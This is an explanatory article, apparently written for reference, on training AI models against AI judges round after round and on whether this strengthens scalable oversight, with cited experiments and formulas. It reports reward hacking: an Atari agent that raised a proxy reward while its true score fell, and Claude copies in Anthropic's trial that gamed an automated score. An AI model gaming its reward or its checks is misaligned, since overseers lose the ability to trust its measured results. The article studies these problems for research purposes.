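# Iterated training of AI critics and whether it strengthens oversight

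## How a model is trained on another model's judgements, round after round

In iterated critic training, one AI model judges another's answers, developers train the answering model on those judgements, and the improved model then supplies the next judge. This cycle can improve a model's answers without a person marking each one. It might also give people a better way to check models whose work they can no longer check unaided, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of scalable oversight research as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

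### Generators, judges and critics

Most of these models are large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governorship of Florida and facts about the calendar. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful, and training on judgements is a large part of it.

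Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write mathematical proofs. This model is the generator (often called the "policy" or "solver" in papers). A second model, the judge, gives each proof a verdict or a score. A verifier is a judge that decides whether the proof is correct. A critic describes in words what is wrong, for instance that line four divides by a number that may be zero. A reward model is a judge that has learned from comparisons between answers to output a single number, which the developer then trains the generator to raise. One network can fill several of these roles under different instructions, so an improved generator can become the next judge. Ground truth is the correct label, taken from an answer key, a program or an expert, that does not depend on the models in the loop.

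### Where the judgements come from

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human ratings can supply the reward, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that they are costly, slow and inconsistent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model for most of the scoring.

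Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired a team of 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to learn from. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model $r$ on every pair within each ranking. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss that training reduces is

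$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A difference in reward therefore stands for a probability. If one answer leads by 1 point, the reward model puts the chance that a person would prefer it at 73%; a lead of 2 points means 88%. In the last step the researchers trained the generator to raise $r$. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time.

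The reward model was less accurate than that result suggests. In a cross-check, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. These models correctly predicted about 72% of preferences in the training groups and about 70% in the group left out.

A generator that trains hard against an imperfect score tends to find answers that the score overrates. The usual brake is a penalty on KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the trained generator's distribution of answers, $\pi$, has moved from its starting one, $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained generator's own answers. If the two distributions agree, the divergence is zero. If the trained generator always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gave that answer one time in eight, it is $\log 8$,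 or about 2.1. With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the start.

This objective has a known best solution, the starting model reweighted by reward, with $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two answers to one prompt face each other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses the cancellation to do without a separate reward model. The generator trains straight on the preference pairs, with the loss

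$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as much easier to implement and tune than RLHF, and as a standard choice for models with public weights. DPO is also convenient in a training loop because the judge only has to pick the better of two answers.

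The preferences used in RLHF don't have to come from people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies them. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a two-part method that the developer Anthropic published in 2022. In one part, a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of written principles, and developers fine-tune on the revisions. In the other, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers, and RLHF then proceeds as usual on those picks.

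Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. The distinction matters in a repeated loop because noise averages out over many judgements, whereas a biased judge makes the same mistake on a given kind of answer each time it is asked. For example, a marker that always accepts proofs ending in a confident summary will still accept them however many times it rereads them. Lambert also points to several studies in which language models rated their own answers above those of other models, which is a problem in a loop where the judge and generator are derived from the same model.

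For some tasks, a program can judge the generator's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), software compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the generator's code against tests. Software can also check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but it can't check proofs in ordinary English or most of what people ask of language models. Rubrics, which spread from late 2024, are meant to make more of these tasks checkable. A rubric lists specific criteria for one prompt, and a judge model marks the answer against each one. Lambert describes this as a nearly verifiable reward.

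### One round of the loop

Write $G_k$ for the generator at round $k$ and $J_k$ for the judge. A round then runs as follows.

1. $G_k$ writes several answers to each prompt, say eight attempts at each theorem.
2. $J_k$ scores every answer or picks the better one of each pair.
3. Developers train $G_k$ on those scores, by reinforcement learning or DPO, and obtain $G_{k+1}$.
4. Developers make the next judge, $J_{k+1}$, from $G_{k+1}$ or by retraining $J_k$, and the next round begins.

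The designs differ most in how they make the next judge. The simplest option is to give $G_{k+1}$ a marking instruction without training it further. Another is to train it as a judge, on fresh human comparisons or on answers that a program has checked for correctness. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their reward-model and generator steps "can be iterated continuously", with people comparing answers from the current best generator each time, though most of their own comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A developer can also skip this step and use a frozen judge, which stays the same while the generator trains against it.

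*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. The process can still include outside verifiers and teacher models. One reason the paper gives for interest in such loops is that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches the level of the people marking it.

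Two scores describe how well a loop is working: the proxy score, which the generator trains to raise, and the true score, which is the quality the proxy should measure. The loop works while both rise. Overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, begins when the proxy score keeps rising but the true score starts to fall. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new game-playing agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's play kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply. A collapse is a fall of this kind, often sudden, in which true quality drops while the proxy score stays high or keeps rising. A loop can also reach saturation, where further rounds bring no gain.

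### Two proposals from 2018

Two papers published a few weeks apart in the autumn of 2018 developed the idea of a training signal that grows along with the model. One of them, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), starts with tasks that no single person can perform or mark, such as designing a city's transit system. In its method, iterated amplification, a human expert $H$ answers a question with help from several copies of the current model $X$. The expert breaks the question into subquestions, copies of $X$ answer these, and the expert combines the results. Christiano and colleagues call this team $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. $X$ then learns to imitate the team's answers on its own, and it "chases this moving target" because the team improves as $X$ does.

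One of their test tasks shows how this works. A permutation $\sigma$ shuffles 64 items, and the task is to find where an item $x$ ends up after a given number of shuffles. The expert can look up the result of a single shuffle and knows how to split the problem, for example by treating sixteen shuffles as eight followed by eight more. Once $X$ can answer questions about eight shuffles, the expert can answer a question about sixteen by calling $X$ twice. $X$ then trains on these answers, never on an answer key, and learns to handle sixteen shuffles in one step.

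On five tasks of this sort, $X$ learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The team's accuracy at a given level of difficulty was slightly lower than $X$'s at the level below, because the team succeeds only if several of $X$'s answers are all right.

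The expert in these experiments was a hand-coded algorithm, so they didn't test whether people can break up messy real problems in the same way. The method's key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of $X$ can outperform one copy. Christiano and colleagues say that even a small advantage, such as 10%, would provide a useful signal.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, is the closer precursor of today's loops because it centres on judging. A user first trains an agent $A_1$ with an ordinary reward model. Each agent $A_{k-1}$ then helps the user evaluate the work of agent $A_k$, and the user's assisted judgements train the reward model for $A_k$. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading each draft in full would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, trace character development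 and check the grammar. Each task is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the helpers in the same way.

The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues state this assumption and support it with an analogy from complexity theory, borrowed from a proposal to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Formally, the agent looks for an $x$ that makes a checkable statement $\varphi(x)$ true. Adding a helper that responds to the proposal changes the problem to $\exists x\,\forall y\,\varphi(x,y)$, and each further level of helpers adds another alternation of "there exists" and "for all". With enough levels, this form covers nearly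 every statement that mathematicians care about. Judging a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question oneself, but asking for an explanation as well usually makes evaluation easier again.

As $k$ grows, the user does less of the evaluation and relies more on the helpers. Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes of $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger mistakes in the training of $A_k$, or whether the process can dampen them. They suggest that if one could bound how much these mistakes accumulate, trust in the whole chain would follow step by step, as in a proof by induction. Their design keeps a person in every round and gives the helper a simpler task than that of the agent it helps to evaluate. Many later loops relax both conditions.

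### The place of the loop in developers' plans

AI judges are already part of ordinary training. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes a main method of alignment training. A judge, "usually" an AI, checks a model's actions against a preference model or a written specification and rewards them accordingly. Pachocki calls the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on how many situations the oversight covers during training.

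Plans for stronger models extend the same arrangement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it amplified oversight. The goal is a verdict as good as the one a human overseer would reach if they understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited time to reflect. The main idea is to have the AI systems themselves help identify those reasons.

In a more ambitious version, AI does the research as well. Jan Leike's 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described building an automated alignment researcher only slightly better than people, aligning it well enough to trust its work, and having it help align its successor. People would supervise by judging the research, on the theory that this is easier than doing the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher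 and says such a system can also be an alignment researcher. The company also concedes that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each idea was scored automatically. The copies far outperformed two human researchers on that score, but some gamed it, including one that bypassed the weak model and had the strong model give the most common answer to each problem. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, and suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from producing ideas to evaluating them. Anthropic's follow-up study in August 2026 used only problems with an objective benchmark, partly because flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors through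 on problems that are harder to judge.

### The argument that the loop compounds

Behind these plans is an argument that each round makes the next one possible. It needs four premises.

1. Judging is easier than producing. The proof marker can tell good attempts from bad ones better than the proof writer can produce good ones on demand. The usual measure of this advantage is the generation-verification gap, the improvement in average quality from keeping the answers a judge prefers instead of all answers.
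2. Training passes the judge's advantage to the generator. After training, the writer produces at the first attempt something like the proofs that the marker would earlier have picked out of eight.
3. A better generator yields a better judge. Whatever the writer has learned about mathematics also helps it, or a marker built from it, to spot errors in harder proofs.
4. The gains arrive faster than the judge's errors do damage. Damage can come from a generator that learns to exploit the errors, or from a next judge that inherits them.

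A little bookkeeping shows how the premises fit together. Let $q_k$ be the average true quality of the generator's answers at round $k$, $g_k$ the generation-verification gap, $t$ the share of that gap which training passes on, and $e_k$ the quality lost in the round because training pushed the generator towards answers that the judge overrates. Then

$$q_{k+1}=q_k+t\,g_k-e_k$$

If judging is easier than producing, $g_k$ is positive, and if training transmits that advantage, $t$ is positive too. These two conditions alone can produce only a first round of improvement. Suppose the gap starts at 10 points, training passes on all of it, and the judge never improves, so the gap halves every round as the generator catches up. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they saturate, never totalling more than 20 points even with no losses. For the gains to continue at full size, the judge has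 to improve quickly enough to keep $g_k$ from shrinking, and for them to compound in the strict sense, $g_k$ has to grow. If $e_k$ overtakes $t\,g_k$, true quality falls, and the proxy score may not reflect the drop.

All of this concerns capability, the true quality of the generator's output. Reliability of oversight is separate, and means how well the judge, and the people who depend on it, can tell right from wrong among the current generator's answers. Suppose the proof writer at first gets 50 proofs in 100 right, and the marker passes all of those along with five of the 50 wrong ones. Of the 55 proofs that pass, 9% are wrong. Some rounds later the writer gets 80 right, but the errors in the other 20 are subtler and the marker passes ten of them. Now 11% of the passed proofs are wrong, and the marker catches half of the wrong proofs, down from 90%. A mathematician who relies on the marker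 is slightly worse off, even though the writer is much better. A developer can also improve oversight without improving the writer, by training only the marker.

Measuring capability and reliability separately requires ground truth, which is scarcest where oversight matters most. Recchia and colleagues describe this as a dependency trap, because people want AI systems to extend their abilities in fields where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to get, but they need human judgement to be confident in the systems there. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike lists the two usual ways around this problem. Researchers can test the outcome, for instance by running the code, or they can pay someone more expert for better labels than the experiment itself used, a design known as sandwiching. Leike expects both to stop being viable, because at some point there will be no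 better expert to hire, and nobody would want to run a test to find out whether an agent's long series of actions harms somebody.

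## Models that filter their own answers

The simplest training loop needs only one model. The model samples many answers to each prompt and grades them under a second instruction, and developers fine-tune it on the answers it accepted. The loop uses no ground-truth labels, so any improvement has to come from a difference between the answers the model usually gives and the answers it can recognise as good. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure that difference.

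### The generation-verification gap

Write $f$ for the generator, $g$ for the judge, and $J(f)$ for the average true quality of the generator's answers, such as the share of maths problems it gets right. The judge gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ converts the score into a weight. The reweighted generator is

$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big)$$

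A developer who keeps only the answers above a pass mark is using weights of 1 and 0. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to $w(s)=e^{s/\beta}$, the same exponential reweighting that solves the RLHF objective. The generation-verification gap is the quality that reweighting adds:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 30 of the 40 right ones and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted answers, 67% are right, compared with 40% of all 100, a gap of 27 points. The model is a mediocre judge, but filtering helps whenever it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

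A stronger model might get 90 answers right and accept 81 of them, along with 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The accepted answers would be 94% right, and the gap would be only 4 points, mostly because there was little room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each prompt by the distance between the generator's average quality and a perfect score, then averages over prompts. The relative gap is 0.44 for the weaker model and 0.42 for the stronger one, so the two filters cut the error rate by about the same proportion.

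Fine-tuning then has to carry the filtered quality into the model. If the new model's quality differs from that of the filtered answers by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\;\ge\;\mathrm{gap}(f_t,g)-\varepsilon$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 5 points, the weaker model above improves by at least 22 points in the round. Song and colleagues note that $\varepsilon$ is often small in practice. They also warn against judging a loop by the new model's accuracy alone. Two of their models improved by more than the gap in the first round, because fine-tuning had taught them to put the final answer in the format the marking software required.

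### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, straight from pretraining, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every test question in GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder problems), and marked each answer once. They used three marking methods. In multiple choice, the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct". In chain-of-thought marking, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict or a score out of 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

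Song and colleagues write that small models have no positive gap with almost any method, and name three. Their GSM8K figures support this for only one, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points from multiple-choice marking, and Llama-2 7B gained up to 2.3. But both models gained less than 1 point when they had to justify their verdicts in writing.

Larger models did better on the relative measure. With scores out of 10, the relative gap on GSM8K rose from 0.4% in Llama-2 7B to 12% in Llama-2 70B, and from 1.6% to 14% across the Qwen-2 models. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The trend has some exceptions (the 4B Qwen-1.5 model beat the 7B one), and it disappeared in two of the three families of chat models they tested. The absolute gap showed no clear trend with size.

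They also paired generators with judges of different sizes. The gap grew as the judge got larger. It shrank as the generator got larger and its mistakes became harder to detect. When a small judge filtered a large model's answers, the gap was not always positive, which is discouraging for oversight, where the judge may well be weaker than the model it judges.

Filtering barely helped on some tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the gap stayed below 1 point in every model, including some that answered over 40% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

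On 288 small four-by-four sudokus, only a few of the largest models showed a substantial gap. This result was more surprising, because large sudokus, like the round-trip problem, are far quicker to check than to solve, which should make the gap wide. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Qwen-2 7B gained nothing. *Mind the Gap* suggests that most models' pretraining data included maths marking but not sudoku marking.

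*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that checking a long chain of logical deduction is easier than producing one. Checking falls in a complexity class that a fixed-depth transformer can handle, while producing falls in a harder class. The paper infers that the pooled judgement of several models can start out stronger than any one of them as a generator. The sudoku results show that a given model may still be unable to check a task that is easy to check in this formal sense.

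*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence for hard mathematics. Human annotators marked each step of three models' answers to open-ended problems, and the models then marked their own steps. Except on a few problems, each model agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This is a low bar, because a judge that called every step correct would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were right.

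### What happens when the round repeats

Song and colleagues ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, to see whether the gains continue. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on MATH. It shrank about as quickly for the 72B model as for the 7B one. With multiple-choice marking, the 7B model's gap nearly disappeared after one round.

The 40-in-100 example shows why a gap can close so fast. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and fine-tuning reproduces the accepted answers perfectly. The new model then produces only answers that the judge accepts, 30 right for every 15 wrong. A second pass through the filter removes nothing, so the gap is zero even though a third of the answers are still wrong.

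Now suppose the verdicts are random, with every right answer passing 75% of the time and every wrong one 25%. Each round triples the odds that a surviving answer is right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 67%, then 86%, and then 95% after three rounds. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models mark the same answers 64 times each, and the larger models' verdicts hardly varied on most answers. These models are therefore close to the first case, where asking again doesn't help.

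The loop also made the models' answers less varied. Researchers track this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, so the 7B model became more likely to succeed on the first try but lost some solutions that it used to find occasionally. The loss disappeared when Song and colleagues replaced the model's own verdicts with the answer key, but not when they used the 72B model as the judge. They attribute the loss to questions on which the model settles on a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

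That can't be the whole explanation, because Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found a similar loss with an exact checker. The task was to write a short program that turns one piece of text into another, given two examples. A 4B Qwen3 model was trained only on those of its own programs that also worked on examples it had not seen. With eight samples per task, the original model solved 46% of the easier tasks, and the model trained for two rounds solved 53%. With 64 samples, the original model solved 68% and the trained one only 62%. The original model also solved more tasks at 64 samples in all four repetitions of the training, on both easier and harder tasks. Strozzi attributes this to fine-tuning itself, which concentrates probability on the most common solutions even when the training examples are varied.

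Strozzi's paper offers a useful test of whether a training loop compounds or only amplifies. The loop compounds if its gains accelerate or if the trained model exceeds what the original could reach with many samples. Otherwise it only amplifies. In the paper's runs, the average gain fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on harder ones. Even a perfect judge can only select among the answers the model generates, so selection can't help with problems the model never solves. Two rounds on one small model are weak evidence about longer training, and Strozzi cites other work in which models given prolonged reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model never had.

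Qi, Baby and colleagues directly compared self-marking with correct labels in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026). In their puzzles, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which. They trained Gemma 3 4B by DPO on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model marked each answer several times, and ambiguous cases were left out.

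| Training | Accuracy on all puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-marking | 40.7% |
| Two rounds of self-marking | 43.3% |
| Three rounds of self-marking | 44.1% |
| One round with correct labels | 46.6% |
| One round of self-marking, then one with correct labels | 53.2% |

The self-marking figures show the best result from four pass marks at each round. In the third round, the other three pass marks gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the second-round result, so the last small gain may be luck. The final row gives clearer evidence that the model's own judgement was limiting its progress. Correct labels added about 12 points, whereas another round of its own verdicts added 3 at most.

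*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer run. The model, Gemma 4 E2B, writes its own exam questions from a list of topics. It keeps a question only if it reaches the same answer in a fresh attempt and after the question is paraphrased, and it discards questions it already answers reliably. A slowly updated copy of the model then receives the answer as a hint, and the model trains to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 37.5% to 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven, then fell to 46.2% after twelve and was the same after twenty.

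Seven rounds is more than two or three, but each round here used only 285 questions, far less training than in Song and colleagues' experiments. About half of the 10-point gain appeared even with both filters switched off, so the model's judging accounts for only part of it. When the same model could reason before answering, it started at 69.9% and gained just 1.2 points. Sick and colleagues say the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has, and that its consistent errors still get into the training data.

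### Two rates of improvement

Whether a loop stalls depends on how fast the judge improves compared with the generator. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model this with a pair of equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer, averaged over prompts, so lower values mean greater ability.

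$U_s$, the uncertainty of an ordinary sampled answer, represents the generator. $U_v$, the uncertainty of an answer the model has selected, represents the judge. To select that answer, the model writes 16 answers, drops those it scores below a pass mark, and keeps the remaining one with the highest probability after adjusting for length. The model also trains on the selected answer.

Sun and colleagues assume that a single driving force $E$, which rises with the gap $G=U_s-U_v$, improves both abilities:

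$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-aE,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-bE$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the training prompts, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which generating and judging respond. Take the simplest case, $E=kG$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-(a-b)\,kG,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G(t)=G_0\,e^{-(a-b)kt}$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, the gap decays exponentially. Adding up the improvement along the way gives the generator's final uncertainty:

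$$U_s(\infty)=U_s(0)-\frac{a}{a-b}\,G_0$$

Suppose the generator starts at 1.0 and the judge at 0.6, with $a=2$, $b=1$ and $k=0.5$. The initial gap is 0.4, so the generator improves by 0.8 in total and the judge by 0.4, and both settle at 0.2. By $t=2$ the generator is already at 0.49, having made nearly two thirds of its eventual progress. If the judge doesn't improve at all, $b$ is zero and the generator stops at 0.6, exactly where the judge began. Changing only $b$ gives four different outcomes:

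| Judge's rate $b$ (with $a=2$) | Gap | Generator's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closes | Settles at 0.6 |
| 1 | Closes | Settles at 0.2 |
| 2 | Stays at 0.4 | Falls steadily, by 0.4 per unit of time |
| 3 | Widens | Falls faster and faster |

Progress stays steady only if judging improves as fast as generating, and it compounds only if judging improves faster. Even then, these equations could describe only part of training, because uncertainty can't fall below zero. In the third row, the judge's uncertainty would reach zero at $t=1.5$.

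Sun and colleagues assume from the start that $a$ exceeds $b$, which rules out the last two rows and partly builds saturation into the model. They can still test whether real training follows the predicted curve, and over ten passes it did. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on GSM8K and MATH, and the measured gap narrowed. This supports the assumption for the small models they trained, but it doesn't explain why judging should improve more slowly or show that it must.

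The formula also implies that lowering the judge's initial uncertainty can lower the generator's final uncertainty by a larger amount. In the example with $b=1$, lowering the first by 0.1 lowers the second by 0.2. As a rough test of outside help, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the chosen answers with answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.2-3B then reached about 52.5% on MATH training problems, against 49.2% without help, and it made little difference whether the outside answers came early, late or throughout. The outside answers didn't help on GSM8K. The small model imitated DeepSeek-V3's answers directly, so the experiment was closer to a test of teaching than of better judging.

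### Uncertainty as a stand-in for correctness

Anyone can compute a model's uncertainty without an answer key. But a model can be confidently wrong, and this loop trains it on answers to which it already assigns high probability. Its uncertainty would tend to fall even if those answers were no better than the rest. Researchers call this concentration on likely answers sharpening, and it can end in collapse when training rewards agreement.

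Sun and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy during training. It was between −0.67 and −0.99 for every combination of model and dataset except Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, where it was about +0.17. Any two quantities that drift steadily over ten passes will correlate, so the strong correlations are less reassuring than they look. For example, Phi-3-mini with true-or-false marking on MATH had a correlation of −0.90, even though its accuracy began to fall after several passes while its uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model was learning from wrong answers in which it had high confidence.

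In another run, Llama-3.2-3B's chosen answers on GSM8K grew less accurate as training went on. After eight passes they were less accurate than its ordinary answers, so the gap in correctness had turned negative and the filter was making the training data worse. In the equations, the gap in uncertainty only shrinks towards its limit, so a developer who watched only uncertainty could think the loop was safely levelling off.

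### Whether judging keeps pace

The condition for compounding therefore has to hold for correctness, and researchers have made a few direct measurements of how a model's judging changes when it trains to answer better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate did not improve its ability to check its own answers. In the equations, this means $b$ is close to zero, so the generator can catch up with the judge but not improve it. Qi and colleagues found a more favourable result on their logic puzzles, where Gemma 3 4B marked answers more accurately after one round of self-training. However, they measured this on the puzzles used for training, and the gains in solving still shrank over the next two rounds.

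Larger models seem to do better at this. Qi and colleagues also tried having the model criticize and revise its own answers, then train on pairs in which a rejected answer became an accepted one. One round of this brought the 12B model to 52.8% on the puzzles, close to the 53.6% reached with correct labels. The 1B model gained nothing, partly because its feedback often turned right answers into wrong ones. The larger model's advantage came from pretraining, though, and a single round can't show whether its judging would keep improving over repeated rounds.

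Training a model directly to judge its own answers looks more promising. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, training a model to check its answers also made it better at producing them, and on several benchmarks the model did about as well as one trained to generate in the usual way. Another method in the paper alternates the two, with a phase of verification training after every few steps of generation training.

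## Models that score their own answers and learn to score better

A generator trained against a judge of fixed ability tends to stop improving once it catches up with the judge, so researchers have tried to improve the judge in the same training loop. This is hardest on open-ended tasks, such as drafting an email or explaining a concept, where there is no answer key to train the judge on.

### One model in both roles

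In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to score them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. To teach it to score, they took Open Assistant prompts with several answers that people had ranked, and had a preliminary version of the model write a justification and a score out of 5 for each answer. They kept 1,630 of these evaluations as training examples, all from cases where the model's scores put the answers in the same order as people had.

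In each round, the model wrote four answers to each newly written prompt. It scored every answer three times, adding a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. The answers to each prompt with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs by DPO. The first round used about 4,000 pairs and the second about 7,000. The first of the paper's three iterations is the fine-tuning on human data, so the model trained on its own scores only twice.

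Yuan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 to measure how well the model answered prompts. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. To measure how well the model judged answers, they counted how often it put two answers in the same order as people did.

| Training so far | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% |
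| Human-written answers and marking examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| One round on its own scores | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Two rounds on its own scores | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate rose by about 5 points in each round, with little sign of slowing. The model also got better at marking answers, even though the loop contained no new marking examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that marking is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that follows instructions better also marks better.

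Self-scoring improved the model's judging only slightly, though. Two rounds of it raised agreement with people by 3.0 points, compared with 13.6 from the human-ranked examples. The test contained only 541 answers, so chance could account for a point or two of the smaller gain. Two of the four other measures of judging that Yuan and colleagues report did not improve in the last round. The wording of the marking instruction mattered far more than self-scoring. Before any training in marking, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs under the points scheme, but on only 26.6% under an instruction that described five levels of quality.

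The gains in answering are also hard to interpret, because the average answer became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds. AI judges, including the model itself and GPT-4, tend to favour long answers. Human readers also favoured the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but those readers were the researchers. On tests with an answer key, the model got slightly worse. Its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the trivia set Natural Questions.

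Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran self-rewarding on the Qwen2.5-Math models and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The 72B model scored 57.1% after its initial fine-tuning, then 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8% over three rounds. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single score for a long solution is too coarse to learn from. In their alternative, the model proposes six versions of the next step, compares them in pairs, and trains on the best and worst. With this change, the 72B model rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, and the 7B model from 51.3% to 55.7%.

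These averages are less reliable than they look because two of the six benchmarks are contests, each so small that one problem moves its score by 2.5 points or more. The 72B model's final drop comes entirely from those two contests. On the much larger MATH benchmark, step-by-step judging helped the 7B model (69.5% to 73.3%, against 69.0% to 70.2% for ordinary self-rewarding) but made little difference to the 72B model. The step judge also started with outside help, learning from about 4,200 comparisons on which OpenAI's o1 and a separately trained step-marking model had agreed.

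### A judge of judgements

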